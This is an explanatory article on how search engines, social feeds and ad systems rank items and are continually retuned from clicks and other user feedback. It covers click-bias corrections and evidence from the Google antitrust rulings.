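# What search and ranking systems optimise when they are continually adjusted from user feedback

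## What is a ranking system, and which parts of it are adjusted?

A ranking system is software that scores candidate items for a user or a query and shows them in order of score. The items can be web pages, posts, videos, songs, products or advertisements. Search engines, social media feeds, video sites and online shops depend on ranking systems because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. According to Google's *Systems and processes designed to surface useful information*, web search involves sorting hundreds of billions of pages.

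A ranking system orders results by a rule, not by an editor's choices. Engineers write part of the rule, and computers fit the rest to records of what earlier users clicked, how long they watched, and whether they came back. Companies keep changing both parts for as long as the system is in use.

### One request, stage by stage

X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code for its "For You" feed, and the notes to its May release describe how the feed handles a request (X, 2026). When a user opens the feed, the software looks up their recent actions and the accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, a step called retrieval or candidate generation. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from other accounts. To find posts from other accounts, a model turns the user's history into a list of numbers and each post into another, and a search picks the posts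 whose numbers best match the user's. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports about 1,700 candidates per request for the version X released in 2025.

Retrieval has to be crude because it has to be fast. *MUSE* (2025), which covers display advertising at the Chinese shopping site Taobao, says that a system typically has a few hundred milliseconds to narrow billions of items to a personal selection, with about a thousand items left after retrieval. At LinkedIn, according to *Connected Content Retriever* (2026), a first filter cuts billions of documents to tens of thousands and a model scores those, all in about 120 milliseconds. Designers deliberately let too much through retrieval, because later stages can push a dull post down but can't bring back a good one that retrieval missed.

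Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and old posts. The age limit in X's 2025 code was 48 hours.

Scoring comes next. A model estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen actions, among them a like, a reply, a click, a block and a report. A scoring formula turns the fifteen probabilities into one number:

score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … + w₁₅ × P(action₁₅)

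Each w is a weight, which at X is positive for likes, reposts and shares and negative for blocks, mutes and reports. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three actions, that a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B, with chances of 6%, 3% and 0.5%, scores 0.06 + 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.11, so post A ranks first. If engineers double the weight of a reply, A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.41, so B ranks first even though the predictions haven't changed.

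X's software then lowers the scores of posts by an author who already has others in the list, so that one account cannot fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. With the default settings in the 2025 code, a reply from an account the user did not follow had its score cut by a quarter twice, leaving 0.5625 of the original. Other companies use this re-ranking stage for other purposes too; *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetisation. Finally, X's software takes the top posts, checks again for deleted posts, spam and violence, and inserts advertisements.

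*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes much the same stages for large video sites such as YouTube: candidate generation, prediction of behaviour, combination of the predictions into one score, and re-ranking. Some newer systems merge these stages. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a single model at the streaming service Yandex Music that replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and the ranking models behind them, and *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar replacement at the short-video app Kuaishou. Engineers still have to choose weights when the stages are merged. Sona's engineers, for example, had to test how much a predicted like should add to a song's score.

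### Search, feeds and advertising

In web search, a user types a query to express a need, which a result may or may not meet. Google explains that for the query "dogs", its software checks whether a page offers more than the keyword, such as pictures, videos or a list of breeds. An outsider can also judge whether the page fits the query. A short visit can be a success, because someone who finds the answer immediately may then leave.

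A feed has no query. On Yandex Music's smart-speaker stream, for example, playback starts without the listener naming an artist, a genre or a mood. The system has to infer what would suit the listener from past behaviour, and no one can check the result against a stated request. Telling good results from bad therefore depends much more on what users do next.

In the pay-per-click auctions common in advertising, each advertiser offers a price for a click, and the system multiplies that price by the predicted probability of a click. An offer of $2 with a 1% chance of a click is worth 2 cents per showing, so it loses to an offer of 50 cents with a 6% chance, which is worth 3 cents. Prediction errors therefore directly cost somebody money. One screen often combines auctioned ads with separately ranked results. Google, for example, states that advertisers can pay to appear in marked sections but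 that nobody can buy a better position among the search results.

### Feedback, proxies, policies and rewards

Implicit feedback is user behaviour, such as clicking, watching, scrolling past or returning. Explicit feedback is an opinion or preference that users state deliberately, through a survey answer, a rating, a written instruction or a tap on "not interested". X's model predicts some of each. A like is a borderline case because users give it deliberately, but companies generally count it as engagement, along with clicks, replies and time spent.

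Implicit feedback is plentiful and hard to read. Music plays while the listener does something else, so Yandex Music collects mostly plays and skips. A skip may mean that the song is bad, or that it is the wrong song for breakfast. Clicks have a further defect, position bias: items near the top collect more of them because more people see them. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret and much scarcer. A company can make up for some of the scarcity by giving it a large weight, as Twitter did with predicted negative feedback in the formula discussed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

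Companies usually say they want satisfied users, but neither kind of feedback is satisfaction itself. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from a team working on YouTube's recommendations, treats satisfaction as a hidden quantity that shows up in people's behaviour only late, sparsely and with much noise. Companies therefore use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a goal they cannot measure directly. For example, a long watch is a reasonable proxy for having enjoyed a video, but it is wrong when the viewer has fallen asleep.

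Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts to their results. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses what to show in a given situation. In the version that Wu and colleagues set out for YouTube, the situation is a user together with a set of candidate videos, and the choice is an order in which to show them. Every ranking system has a policy in this sense; at X it is the whole procedure of filtering, scoring and sorting. A reward is the number that the designers attach to each outcome. The system learns to maximise the total over time,

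r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present page, r₁ the reward for the next one, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten pages from now counts for about a third of the same reward today. Designers choose γ as well as the rewards, and so decide how far ahead the system takes results into account.

### Three loops of adjustment

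A click can change the next page even if nobody adjusts the system. The software adds the click to the user's history and reads that history at the next request, so the same model and formula produce a different order. Adjustment changes the model or formula itself, which can also alter what other people see. It happens in three loops that run at very different speeds.

The fastest loop changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions. Logs record what the system showed and what the user then did. A training program compares the logs with the model's predictions and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. Yandex Music sends new parameters to its live system every ten minutes, and the median delay between a listener's action and a model that has learned from it is 45 minutes. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side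 Model Updates* (2025) proposes small corrections within the hour, a full update of the parameters every hour, and complete retraining only after days or weeks, when the design changes. Wu and colleagues described YouTube's ranking model as training continuously on the past few days of logs. People design this loop, and automatic checks can stop a bad update, but the updates are too frequent for anyone to review each new set of parameters.

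A slower loop changes the scoring weights and the design of the system. Engineers alter a weight, add a filter or rebuild a model, then run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the changed system and others keep the existing one. The company keeps the change if it sufficiently improves the launch metric, the measure chosen for such decisions. X stores its weights as settings outside the model and can use different values for different groups of users, so engineers can test a new weight without retraining anything. Effects on satisfaction take days or weeks to appear, and finding good settings takes longer. Wang and colleagues mention that several months of adjusting one set of reward settings by hand failed to improve both of the measures they cared about. A large company can still make many changes by running tests side by side. Google reports 4,781 launches in its search engine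 for 2023.

Engineers can use logs to check whether a model predicts replies accurately, but they need more than logs to decide how much a reply should count. For example, Wu and colleagues at YouTube used the model's error on logged data to tune technical training settings, such as how many examples the program processes at once, but used live experiments to tune the settings of the reward.

The slowest loop changes the measures of success. Managers may decide that clicks were a poor guide and judge later tests by time spent, or replace time spent with surveys or how often people return. These changes usually take somewhere between months and years, but that is a rough estimate because companies publish much less about these decisions than about their models. It makes sense for this loop to be slow, because a new measure needs a track record before anyone can trust it, and results under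 the old and new measures are hard to compare. Engineers must also revisit the weights they chose to improve the old measure.

### Four meanings of "the objective"

When people who work on ranking systems say "the objective", they can mean any of four things. The first is the training loss, the number that training minimises, which is usually the model's error in predicting user actions. The second is the scoring formula or, in reinforcement learning, the reward. The third is the launch metric. The fourth is the company's purpose, which may be its published mission, its income, or a mixture of the two.

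Engineers themselves keep these apart. *ReAlign* (2026) separates the business weights, which people set by hand to express how much a click or a share matters, from the weights that balance the model's errors during training. Wang and colleagues write the relation between training and launch metric as one problem inside another:

θ*(Φ) = the θ that minimises L(θ, Φ)

Φ* = the Φ that maximises M(θ*(Φ))

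Here θ stands for the parameters, Φ for everything the engineers choose (such as the model's structure and the definition of the reward), L for the training loss and M for the measures of success in live use. Training solves the upper line for a given Φ, and the engineers search for the Φ that does best on the lower line. Wang and colleagues write that a match between the reward and the live measures is "not guaranteed", because a model can get better at predicting a badly chosen reward while users grow less satisfied. A smaller loss also does not show that one reward is better than another. A model that predicts only clicks will have a smaller loss than one that predicts both clicks and satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict.

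An invented video site shows how much the four can differ. Its model predicts clicks, its formula multiplies the chance of a click by the minutes a viewer would then watch, its A/B tests favour changes that increase daily visits, and its owner sells advertising. The site must choose one of three videos for the top of one viewer's page.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched after a click | Score (expected minutes) |
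|---|---|---|---|
| Prank clip | 20% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Episode of a crime series | 10% | 12 | 1.2 |
| Concert film | 5% | 60 | 3.0 |

The model's three percentages are right, so its training loss is low. That loss does not depend on which video is ranked first. The formula puts the concert film at the top, whereas ranking by clicks would put the prank clip there.

The engineers now test a change that triples the score of series episodes, which raises the crime episode's score to 3.6 and moves it to the top of the page. In the test, total watch time falls by 2% because fewer people watch a long film, but daily visits rise by 1% because people come back for the next episode. The change reduces watch time, which the formula is meant to increase, but the site keeps it because it judges changes by their effect on daily visits. After a few hundred such tests, the system will be closely tuned to increase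 daily visits, even though its formula has no term for them.

The owner may still be unhappy if income falls while the launch metric rises. This happens if advertisers avoid crime series and the extra visits therefore bring in less money than the lost hours of concert film did. The owner can then change the metric, for instance to visits in which the viewer sees an advertisement, and the engineers start testing again. Real measures often move together more closely than the ones in this example, since people who never watch anything don't come back either. How closely has to be measured in each case, and *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025), on online shops, cautions that the link between click rates and business results may be weaker than people often assume.

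## How is a user's click turned into a training signal?

For each search, the log used for training records the query, the results in the order shown, and the links the user clicked. The simplest training method treats each click as a vote for a result and each missing click as a vote against it. Researchers call this naive training because clicks depend on much more than the quality of the result.

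### Why a click is not a vote

Users can only click results they see, and most read from the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students who were answering ten questions with Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often, but paid much less attention to those below the sixth or seventh, which they had to scroll to see.

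The first two results got similar attention, but the first got far more clicks. It may have been the better result, so in a second round the researchers secretly swapped the top two for some students and asked judges to rate the summaries. When the judges preferred the first result's summary, students who clicked only one of the two chose the first result 15 times and the second once. When the judges preferred the second result's summary, these students still chose the first result 10 times and the second 7 times. The numbers are small, but they show that position affected clicks even among students who had probably seen both results. Joachims and colleagues suspected that the students trusted Google to put the best result on top, and called the effect trust bias.

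A click also depends on the alternatives. Another group of students got Google's results in reverse order, and judges rated the results they clicked as worse on average. People seem to choose the best of what they find. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) cites an earlier case from a search engine at Carnegie Mellon University, where people judged three ranking methods to differ substantially in quality, yet the average click fell at about sixth place under all three.

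Finally, logs contain feedback only on what the old system showed. An excellent page ranked 10,000th gets no clicks. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) calls this selection bias and lists it separately from position bias and trust bias.

### Dividing by the chance of being seen

Most corrections start from the examination model, which splits a click into two steps:

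P(click) = P(seen) × P(found relevant)

The first probability depends only on the result's position in the list. The second depends on the query and the result. "Relevant" here means that the user finds the result worth clicking after looking at it.

Suppose the engine shows a result n times in a place where a fraction p of users look, and a fraction r of those who look find it relevant. The expected number of clicks is n × p × r. Dividing the clicks by p leaves n × r, the number to expect if everyone had looked. Here is the calculation for two results, with invented numbers:

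| Result | Place | Seen by | Clicks in 1,000 showings | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100% | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 3 | 40% | 60 | 6% | 15% |

B should rank first even though A got more clicks, because only 400 of the 1,000 users saw B, and 60 of those 400 clicked it.

Training weights each click by 1 divided by the probability that the user saw the result, so a click on A counts once and a click on B counts 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times. This probability is called the propensity, and the method is called inverse propensity weighting. Pollsters do something similar when young people are half as likely to answer a survey, counting each young respondent twice.

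Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, built a training method on this idea. They wanted a ranking in which the relevant results stand as high as possible, so they took as their loss the sum of the places of all relevant results. The log reveals only some of those results, namely the ones that users clicked. The estimate is therefore

estimated loss = sum over clicked results of (place in the new ranking ÷ p)

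where p belongs to the place in which the old system showed the result. If users click whatever they see and find relevant, a relevant result enters this sum with probability p, and when it does, it adds its new place divided by p. On average it adds p × (place ÷ p), which is simply its place. The estimate is therefore right on average for any new ranking, including one that no user has ever seen. Results without clicks don't enter the sum, so nobody has to guess whether users rejected them or overlooked them. The method even tolerates mistaken clicks, as long as people who look at a result click more often when it is relevant than when it is not.

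The method cannot help a relevant result that the old system never showed, because when p is zero there are no clicks to weight. When p is tiny, the weights become huge. A click in a position that one user in a hundred sees counts a hundred times, so a few accidental clicks can move a result up the list. Engineers usually cap the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but brings back some bias. In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, uncorrected clicks gave better rankings than uncapped weights when there was little data. With more data, the corrected method kept improving, while the uncorrected one hardly improved.

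### Measuring what people see

A search engine can't observe where users look, so it has to infer p from clicks. The cleanest way is to show the same result in different positions. If 15% of users click B when it is first and 6% when it is third, the third position gets 6 ÷ 15 = 0.4 times as much attention as the first. This ratio is enough, because multiplying every p by the same number doesn't change which ranking comes out best.

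Joachims and colleagues did this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, the software swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 places. The lowest propensity they found was about 0.12, so a click far down the list counted roughly eight times as much as one at the top. The weights can vary much less elsewhere. *Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) describes one team's method in a contest that year on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Its weights rose from 1 in first place to only 2.51 in tenth.

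Many companies skip the experiment and estimate attention and relevance together from ordinary logs. A common design, the two-tower model, uses two neural networks. One takes the query and the result and produces a relevance score. The other takes the result's place in the ranking, and sometimes the device or the result's height on the screen, and produces a bias score. Training adds the two scores and fits the sum to the clicks. The live system uses only the relevance score.

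This works only if the logs contain enough variety in where results appear. If B always appears third and gets a click in 6% of showings, it may be that 40% of users see it and 15% of those like it, or that 60% see it and 10% of those like it. More data of this kind cannot distinguish the two cases. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that a two-tower model needs either some results to appear in several positions, so that comparisons link every position to every other, or results with similar features to appear in different positions.

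Hager and colleagues also examined a report that two-tower models perform worse when the clicks come from a better ranking system. A good system puts relevant results on top, so position and relevance are correlated in its logs. In their analysis, this correlation does no harm if the model describes user behaviour perfectly. If the model is somewhat wrong, as real models are, a strong ranking system can amplify its errors.

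### Comparing results and comparing rankings

Another approach avoids estimating p. Suppose a user clicks the first, third and seventh results. Joachims argued that someone who reads from the top and clicks the third link has probably seen the second and passed it over. The click on link 3 therefore indicates that it is better than link 2, and the click on link 7 indicates that it is better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. These comparisons don't show whether link 7 is good in any absolute sense. A training program can look for scoring weights that rank the preferred link in each pair higher.

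In the eye-tracking study, these inferred preferences agreed with the judges' in 80.8% of cases. Two judges agreed with each other in 89.5%, so the clicks came fairly close to what explicit ratings could have provided. Preferences can also be inferred when a user rewrites a query. If a user searches for "oed", clicks nothing, and then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result, that result was probably a good answer to "oed" as well.

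The weakness of the method is that skipped results can only produce pairs that contradict the existing order. A user who clicks the first link and leaves produces no pair. A program trained only on these pairs tends to reverse the ranking. Joachims countered this in 2002 by adding artificial pairs in which each clicked link was preferred to randomly chosen candidates, which kept the new ranking close to the old one.

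The same reasoning can be used to compare two whole ranking methods. In interleaving, the software merges the result lists from methods A and B into one, so that wherever a user stops reading, they have seen almost the same number of top results from each. The user doesn't know which method supplied which link. If the user clicks mainly on A's top results, A wins that search. Position bias largely cancels out, because both methods get nearly the same share of the high positions.

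Joachims used interleaving to test a ranking method he had trained on 260 queries from about 20 users in Dortmund. It drew more clicks than Google in 29 searches and fewer in 13, with no difference in the other 46. The users were a small group of computer scientists, so the result is weak evidence about the general public, but it shows that a few hundred searches can be enough to detect a difference.

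Dueling bandit methods learn continuously from such comparisons. They are named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine whose payout a gambler can discover only by playing. In the search version, which Yue and Joachims proposed in 2009, each possible ranking method corresponds to a slot machine, and the engine learns only which of two did better. A typical algorithm changes the current scoring weights slightly at random, interleaves the old and new rankings, and moves a small step towards the new weights if the new ranking wins. It then tries another random change.

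All learning of this kind requires exploration, which means showing some users results that the system does not expect to be best. In its purest form, the system shuffles the whole list at random, so that a result's position no longer depends on its relevance. This can give users worse results. For example, if only 2% of those who see result C would find it relevant, then with A first and C third, the two collect 10 + 0.8 = 10.8 clicks per hundred searches. If the engine swaps them, they collect 2 + 4 = 6. Swapping them in one search out of a hundred lowers the average by only about 0.05 clicks per hundred searches, but the users who see the swapped results still get a worse page. Joachims and colleagues therefore explored only to estimate the propensities and trained on ordinary logs. An engine that never explores avoids showing users these worse pages, but can miss good results indefinitely.

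### Long and short clicks

A click comes before the user has read the page, so engineers also measure dwell time, the time between the click and the user's return to the results. If the user comes back after five seconds and tries another link (a short click), they have probably rejected the page. If they stay for three minutes or never come back (a long click), they have probably found something useful. A training program can give short clicks less weight or drop them.

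The evidence for this is mixed. Studies that Joachims and colleagues reviewed in 2007 found that reading time predicted interest in news stories. In search, however, Kelly and Belkin found in 2004 that it did not indicate relevance, because it varied so much between people and tasks. For example, someone might read a weather forecast in three seconds but spend half an hour on a tax form. In 2005, Fox and colleagues predicted the relevance of single results well by combining reading time with other signs, such as how the user left the page. Reading time therefore works better as one signal among several than as a fixed limit in seconds.

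The eye-tracking study also gives some reason to look beyond the first click. When a student clicked one result and later another, judges who saw only the summaries preferred the later one in 47% of cases, no better than chance. Judges who saw the pages preferred it in 64%. The margins of error are about 15 points either way, but this difference would be expected if students had clicked on promising summaries and found the pages disappointing.

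### Do the corrections work on real traffic?

Inverse propensity weighting improved rankings in a live test by Joachims and colleagues. They collected 21 days of clicks on the scientific search engine, whose engineers had set its scoring weights by hand, and trained one model with the correction and another on raw clicks. They then interleaved the corrected model's results with those of the existing system or the raw-click model. The corrected model beat the existing system in 87 comparisons, lost 48 and tied 83. Against the raw-click model, it won 95, lost 60 and tied 102. Chance alone would rarely produce such margins, although the engine was small and supplied only about 7,000 clicks for training and tuning.

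Baidu made a much larger test possible by releasing logs of more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, together with expert grades from 0 to 4 for the results of about 7,000 queries. The researchers who published the data found that none of four standard corrections clearly beat naive training. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected flaws in that experiment, because even a random order scored better than all of its models, and its propensities were taken from a software library instead of estimated from Baidu's clicks.

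Hager and colleagues cleaned the data, re-estimated the propensities and trained new models. They scored each ranking by adding up the experts' grades for the top ten results, giving less weight to lower positions. The table gives the scores with and without inverse propensity weighting. "Small" models re-rank results using features that a language model computed in advance, and "large" models are language models trained from scratch.

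| Model | What it learns from | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Each result separately | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Small | The whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Large | Each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Large | The whole list | 8.48 | 7.45 |

A random order scored 6.69. Other corrections helped slightly in some set-ups and hurt in others. For the small models, learning from whole lists made a far bigger difference than correcting for position. For the large ones, inverse propensity weighting lowered the score by about one point, nearly as much as learning from whole lists raised it. The best score, 9.54, came from BM25, a formula from the 1990s that matches the words of the query with those of the page and uses no click data.

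The corrections did consistently improve the prediction of clicks, and several independent methods found much the same strong position bias in the logs. Hager and colleagues could therefore rule out the explanation that there was no position bias to correct, but they considered several others. The models trained on top-ten results, while the experts had also graded pages from much further down. Baidu's ranking was already strong, which makes its logs hard to learn from. Experts may also value different pages from those that users choose.

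Newer work on the same data has not overturned the result. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), some of them Baidu researchers, trained models on 485,342 sessions and tested them on expert grades for 5,201 queries. On a scale from 0 to 1, naive training scored 0.4948 and weighting by position scored 0.4925. The team argued that the examination model doesn't account for people stopping once they have what they need, which leaves many good results unclicked even though users saw them. Only about 1.2% of the sessions with clicks had more than two. Adding a second weight, for the chance that a list gets any click at all, raised the score to 0.5020. The gain over naive training was real but small, about 1.5%, and came mainly from rare queries. BM25 scored only 0.4769 in this test, where the trained models could also use a relevance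 score from an existing language model, so its win in the earlier experiment depended partly on which inputs the other models had.

On Baidu's data, correcting for position alone has still not been shown to help, while richer models of user behaviour bring modest improvements. This doesn't refute the earlier live test. The scientific search engine in that test had a hand-tuned ranking that was probably easier to beat, and its results were judged by users' clicks, whereas Baidu's were judged by experts. A correction can help a system find what people will click without helping it find what experts recommend.

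Companies also struggle to tell how well their own corrections work. Gong and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot measure the bias that remains after correction, and they propose a measure that they have tested on standard research benchmarks. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) adds that engineers who lack unbiased data usually choose their settings by testing on the same biased clicks.

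### What a corrected click measures

At best, the correction recovers what users would click if they were equally likely to see every result. Dividing by the chance of being seen doesn't remove trust bias, because trust affects whether users click the top result after they have seen it. A model can include trust as another factor, but estimating that factor requires data.

Even a perfectly corrected click rate measures only how often people click on a result after seeing it, not whether the page is accurate or safe. Suppose that B, the result whose rate rose from 6% to 15%, promises a miracle cure for arthritis, and that A is a sober page from a hospital. The 15% may be accurate, and the corrected system would then move B above A even if the cure were poisonous.

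## What does a web search engine optimise?

Search companies publish little about how they rank pages, and the fullest record of how one of them does it comes from a lawsuit. In 2020 the US Justice Department and most states sued Google for monopolising web search. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that Google had broken antitrust law by paying phone makers, browser developers and mobile carriers to make it the default search engine. The court set out the remedies in a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Both opinions describe ranking in detail because the data that Google collects from its users became a central issue.

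Some of the details have probably changed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025) is a court exhibit with notes of a call between Google's vice president of search and an expert witness for the company. According to the notes, Google was by then rethinking its search software from the ground up and giving language models a larger role.

### Click tables and a learned model

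Google's software computes more than 100 raw signals, such as the number of clicks on a page. It combines them into a smaller set of top-level signals, which measure things like the page's quality and popularity. In the notes, a top-level signal is a weighted sum of logarithms:

top-level signal = a₁ log(x₁) + a₂ log(x₂) + …

Each x is a raw signal and each a is its weight. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 10 clicks to 100 adds as much as a rise from 100 to 1,000, so very popular pages gain less from each further click. A final step turns the top-level signals into one score per page, which determines the page's rank. During the call, Nayak searched for the expert's name and opened an internal screen that showed how each of the ten results scored on each signal.

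Navboost, one of the older signals, is a lookup table that records how often users clicked each page for each query, split by location and type of device. In an invented example, people in Britain who typed "jaguar" on their phones clicked the carmaker's site 6,000 times and a wildlife page 900 times. Navboost would store those counts, but nothing about what "jaguar" means. It can also be used to look up which queries led people to click a given page. The table covers the most recent 13 months, down from 18 before 2017. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data.

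Glue is a larger table of the same kind. It records the query with the user's language, location and device, everything that appeared on the results page (including maps, images and information panels), and what the user did there, such as clicking, hovering or staying for a while. Navboost's data is the part of Glue that covers ordinary web results. A third system stores words that relevant pages should contain, such as "White House" for the query "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue".

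These tables are of little use for a query that nobody has typed before. RankEmbed, a learned model, can handle such a query because it compares meanings. Like X's retrieval model, it turns the query and each page into lists of numbers. It then scores each page by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. If the lists had only two numbers, a query at (0.9, 0.2) and a page at (0.8, 0.1) would score 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, while a page at (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27. Training gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a page about automobile repair can match "fix my car" without sharing a word with it.

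According to the 2025 ruling, RankEmbed was trained on scores from human raters and a percentage of 70 days of search logs (the figure is redacted in the public version). The notes of Nayak's call instead mention a sample from one month. They also describe RankEmbed as strong on common queries and sometimes poor on rare ones, but Nayak testified at the trial that it helped particularly with rare ones. He was testifying about a later version, RankEmbedBERT, which may explain the difference. RankEmbed needed only a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used, and gave better results.

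The learned models have not replaced the tables. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, testified that even MUM, a large language model that Google uses in ranking, had "definitely" not replaced them. Navboost can still beat the newer models on freshness. Nayak said that Google also keeps the older signals because engineers find deep-learning systems much harder to understand and want to still be able to inspect and control part of the ranking.

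### What human raters add

Google also has people rate its results. Following published guidelines, they judge how well a result meets the need behind a query and how trustworthy the page is. Google turns their ratings into a quality score called information satisfaction (IS). To illustrate the scale, Nayak told the court that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point.

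Engineers use the score to test changes. According to Google, raters compare results with and without a proposed change, a live experiment measures how real users respond, and experienced staff review the evidence before a launch. Google also compares its results with competitors'. In one such test, raters viewed Google's and Bing's results for COVID-19 queries side by side.

The rater score leaves out some things that matter to users, including speed. In 2017, Google found that its results page took more than three seconds to load a quarter of the time for certain popular queries, and that Bing's first result arrived sooner in 98% of cases. Google started a programme to cut the delay, and Nayak described the programme as a success. Because speed is a separate measure, people have to decide how much delay better results are worth.

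Rater scores also help train RankEmbed. Google has long told website owners that ratings do not directly affect a page's position. That is consistent with the trial evidence, because a bad rating need not change the position of the page that received it. But a model trained on many ratings will score pages that no rater has seen by the raters' standards, so raters influence the ranking as well as evaluating it.

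According to the notes, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because people can easily manipulate them and they are a poor proxy for a good experience. One early signal compared how often users clicked a link with how often Google had shown it. For a query like "currency conversion", this favoured whichever decent link already ranked first, until an engineer built a version that accounted for position.

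Even unbiased clicks would not always be enough to decide how to rank a page. After reports that the top result for "did the Holocaust occur" came from a Holocaust denier, Google changed its systems to put reliable pages first. Clicks may not have caused that result, but raters who follow the guidelines should give such a page a low rating no matter how many people click on it.

Clicks can also reveal things that raters may miss. When users correct a misspelled query, they show what they meant, and they react to news as soon as it breaks. How often raters and users disagree at Google is not public. The Baidu experiments described earlier suggest that the gap can be large, since better click predictions there did not reliably bring rankings closer to experts' grades. When raters and users disagree about a page on Google, its ranking depends partly on how much weight RankEmbed's training gives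 to each, which Google has not disclosed.

### Data, quality, users and revenue

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Closing Argument* (2025) shows Google's business as a circle in which default placement brings searches, searches produce data, data improves quality, quality brings in money, and the money pays for default placement. The court had accepted much the same account in its 2024 opinion, which puts Google's 2021 advertising revenue at more than $146 billion and its payments for default placement at more than $26 billion, nearly four times all its other search costs combined.

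There is good evidence that user data improves search quality, especially for rare queries. Google receives nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. Michael Whinston, an economist who testified against Google, compared 3.7 million different query phrases on Google and Bing and found that 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. A search engine that has never received a query has no clicks to learn from for that query. Additional data becomes less valuable as it accumulates, as Nayak testified, and newer models need about a billion examples where older ones used up to a trillion. But Google still pays to store 13 months of data, which suggests the company finds it worth the cost.

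It is less clear whether better quality brings many more users. A study by Allcott and colleagues, which the 2025 ruling discusses, estimated that if Bing had Google's data, the share of searches on which users click a result would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, but Bing's market share would shift by only about one percent. The court noted that the study covered only desktop computers, where Bing is already about as good as Google. The effect could be larger on phones, where Bing is much weaker.

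In a 2020 experiment, Google weakened large parts of its ranking system, including Navboost, for about three months. This lowered the IS score by one point, about twice the drop expected from removing Wikipedia from the results. Search revenue fell by 0.66% to 0.99%. The court concluded that Google could let quality drop significantly without losing much money. Nayak cautioned that a larger drop might drive away disproportionately many users. Three months may also be too short for people to give up a habit, particularly when their phones come with Google installed.

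Revenue fell when quality fell in the experiment, and 0.66% of $146 billion is almost $1 billion a year, so the result does not show that Google profits from bad results. It does suggest that the lost revenue is small compared with the loss of quality. Income alone would therefore give Google only a weak reason to keep the rater score high, at least over a few months.

Defaults and quality both affect which search engine people use. On Windows computers, Microsoft's Edge browser comes with Bing as the default, and about 80% of searches in Edge go to Bing. Yet Google handles 80% of all searches on Windows. Most of these Google searches now come through Google's own browser, Chrome, which people have to install themselves. But Google already had an 80% share when Chrome first appeared, so defaults cannot explain all of its success.

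User data increases revenue more directly through advertising. A Google witness confirmed that the models that make predictions for the ad auctions learn from user interactions, and he called one family of them critical to the business. The court also found that Google had used its monopoly to charge more for text ads than a competitive market would have allowed. Because Google could raise prices quietly by adjusting the auctions, the 2025 ruling requires it to disclose material changes to them. The court's main holdings concern default contracts and ad prices, and do not include a finding that Google reordered its ordinary results to earn more.

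Privacy is another area where users' wishes and Google's interests can diverge. In a Google survey, 74% of users wanted the company to keep their data for less than a year, and 49% for a month or less. Google chose 18 months as the default. A company witness said Google wanted more than a year to preserve seasonal patterns, and that 18 months "just felt a little . . . better" than 13. In 2019, some employees proposed copying privacy features from DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine that doesn't track its users. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, first asked for data on how this would affect users and Google's ability to build a good search and advertising system.

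In reply to the wider charge, Google says that it makes money by serving users well. It told the court that it considers users' needs when it changes its search engine, and that people will look elsewhere if it fails to meet them. But it acknowledged that it does not consider whether a change would send users to particular rivals. This fits the 2020 experiment. Engineers work to raise the rater score and improve live test results, but competition puts only limited pressure on them to do so.

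### What Google must share

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reasoned that Google had gained part of its data through illegal contracts and should therefore share some of it. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to provide that data to approved competitors for no more than it costs to supply. The order distinguishes between records of what users did and the systems that Google built from those records.

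| Google must share | Google may keep |
|---|---|
| User data behind Glue, such as queries, clicks and hovers | The signals and models built from it |
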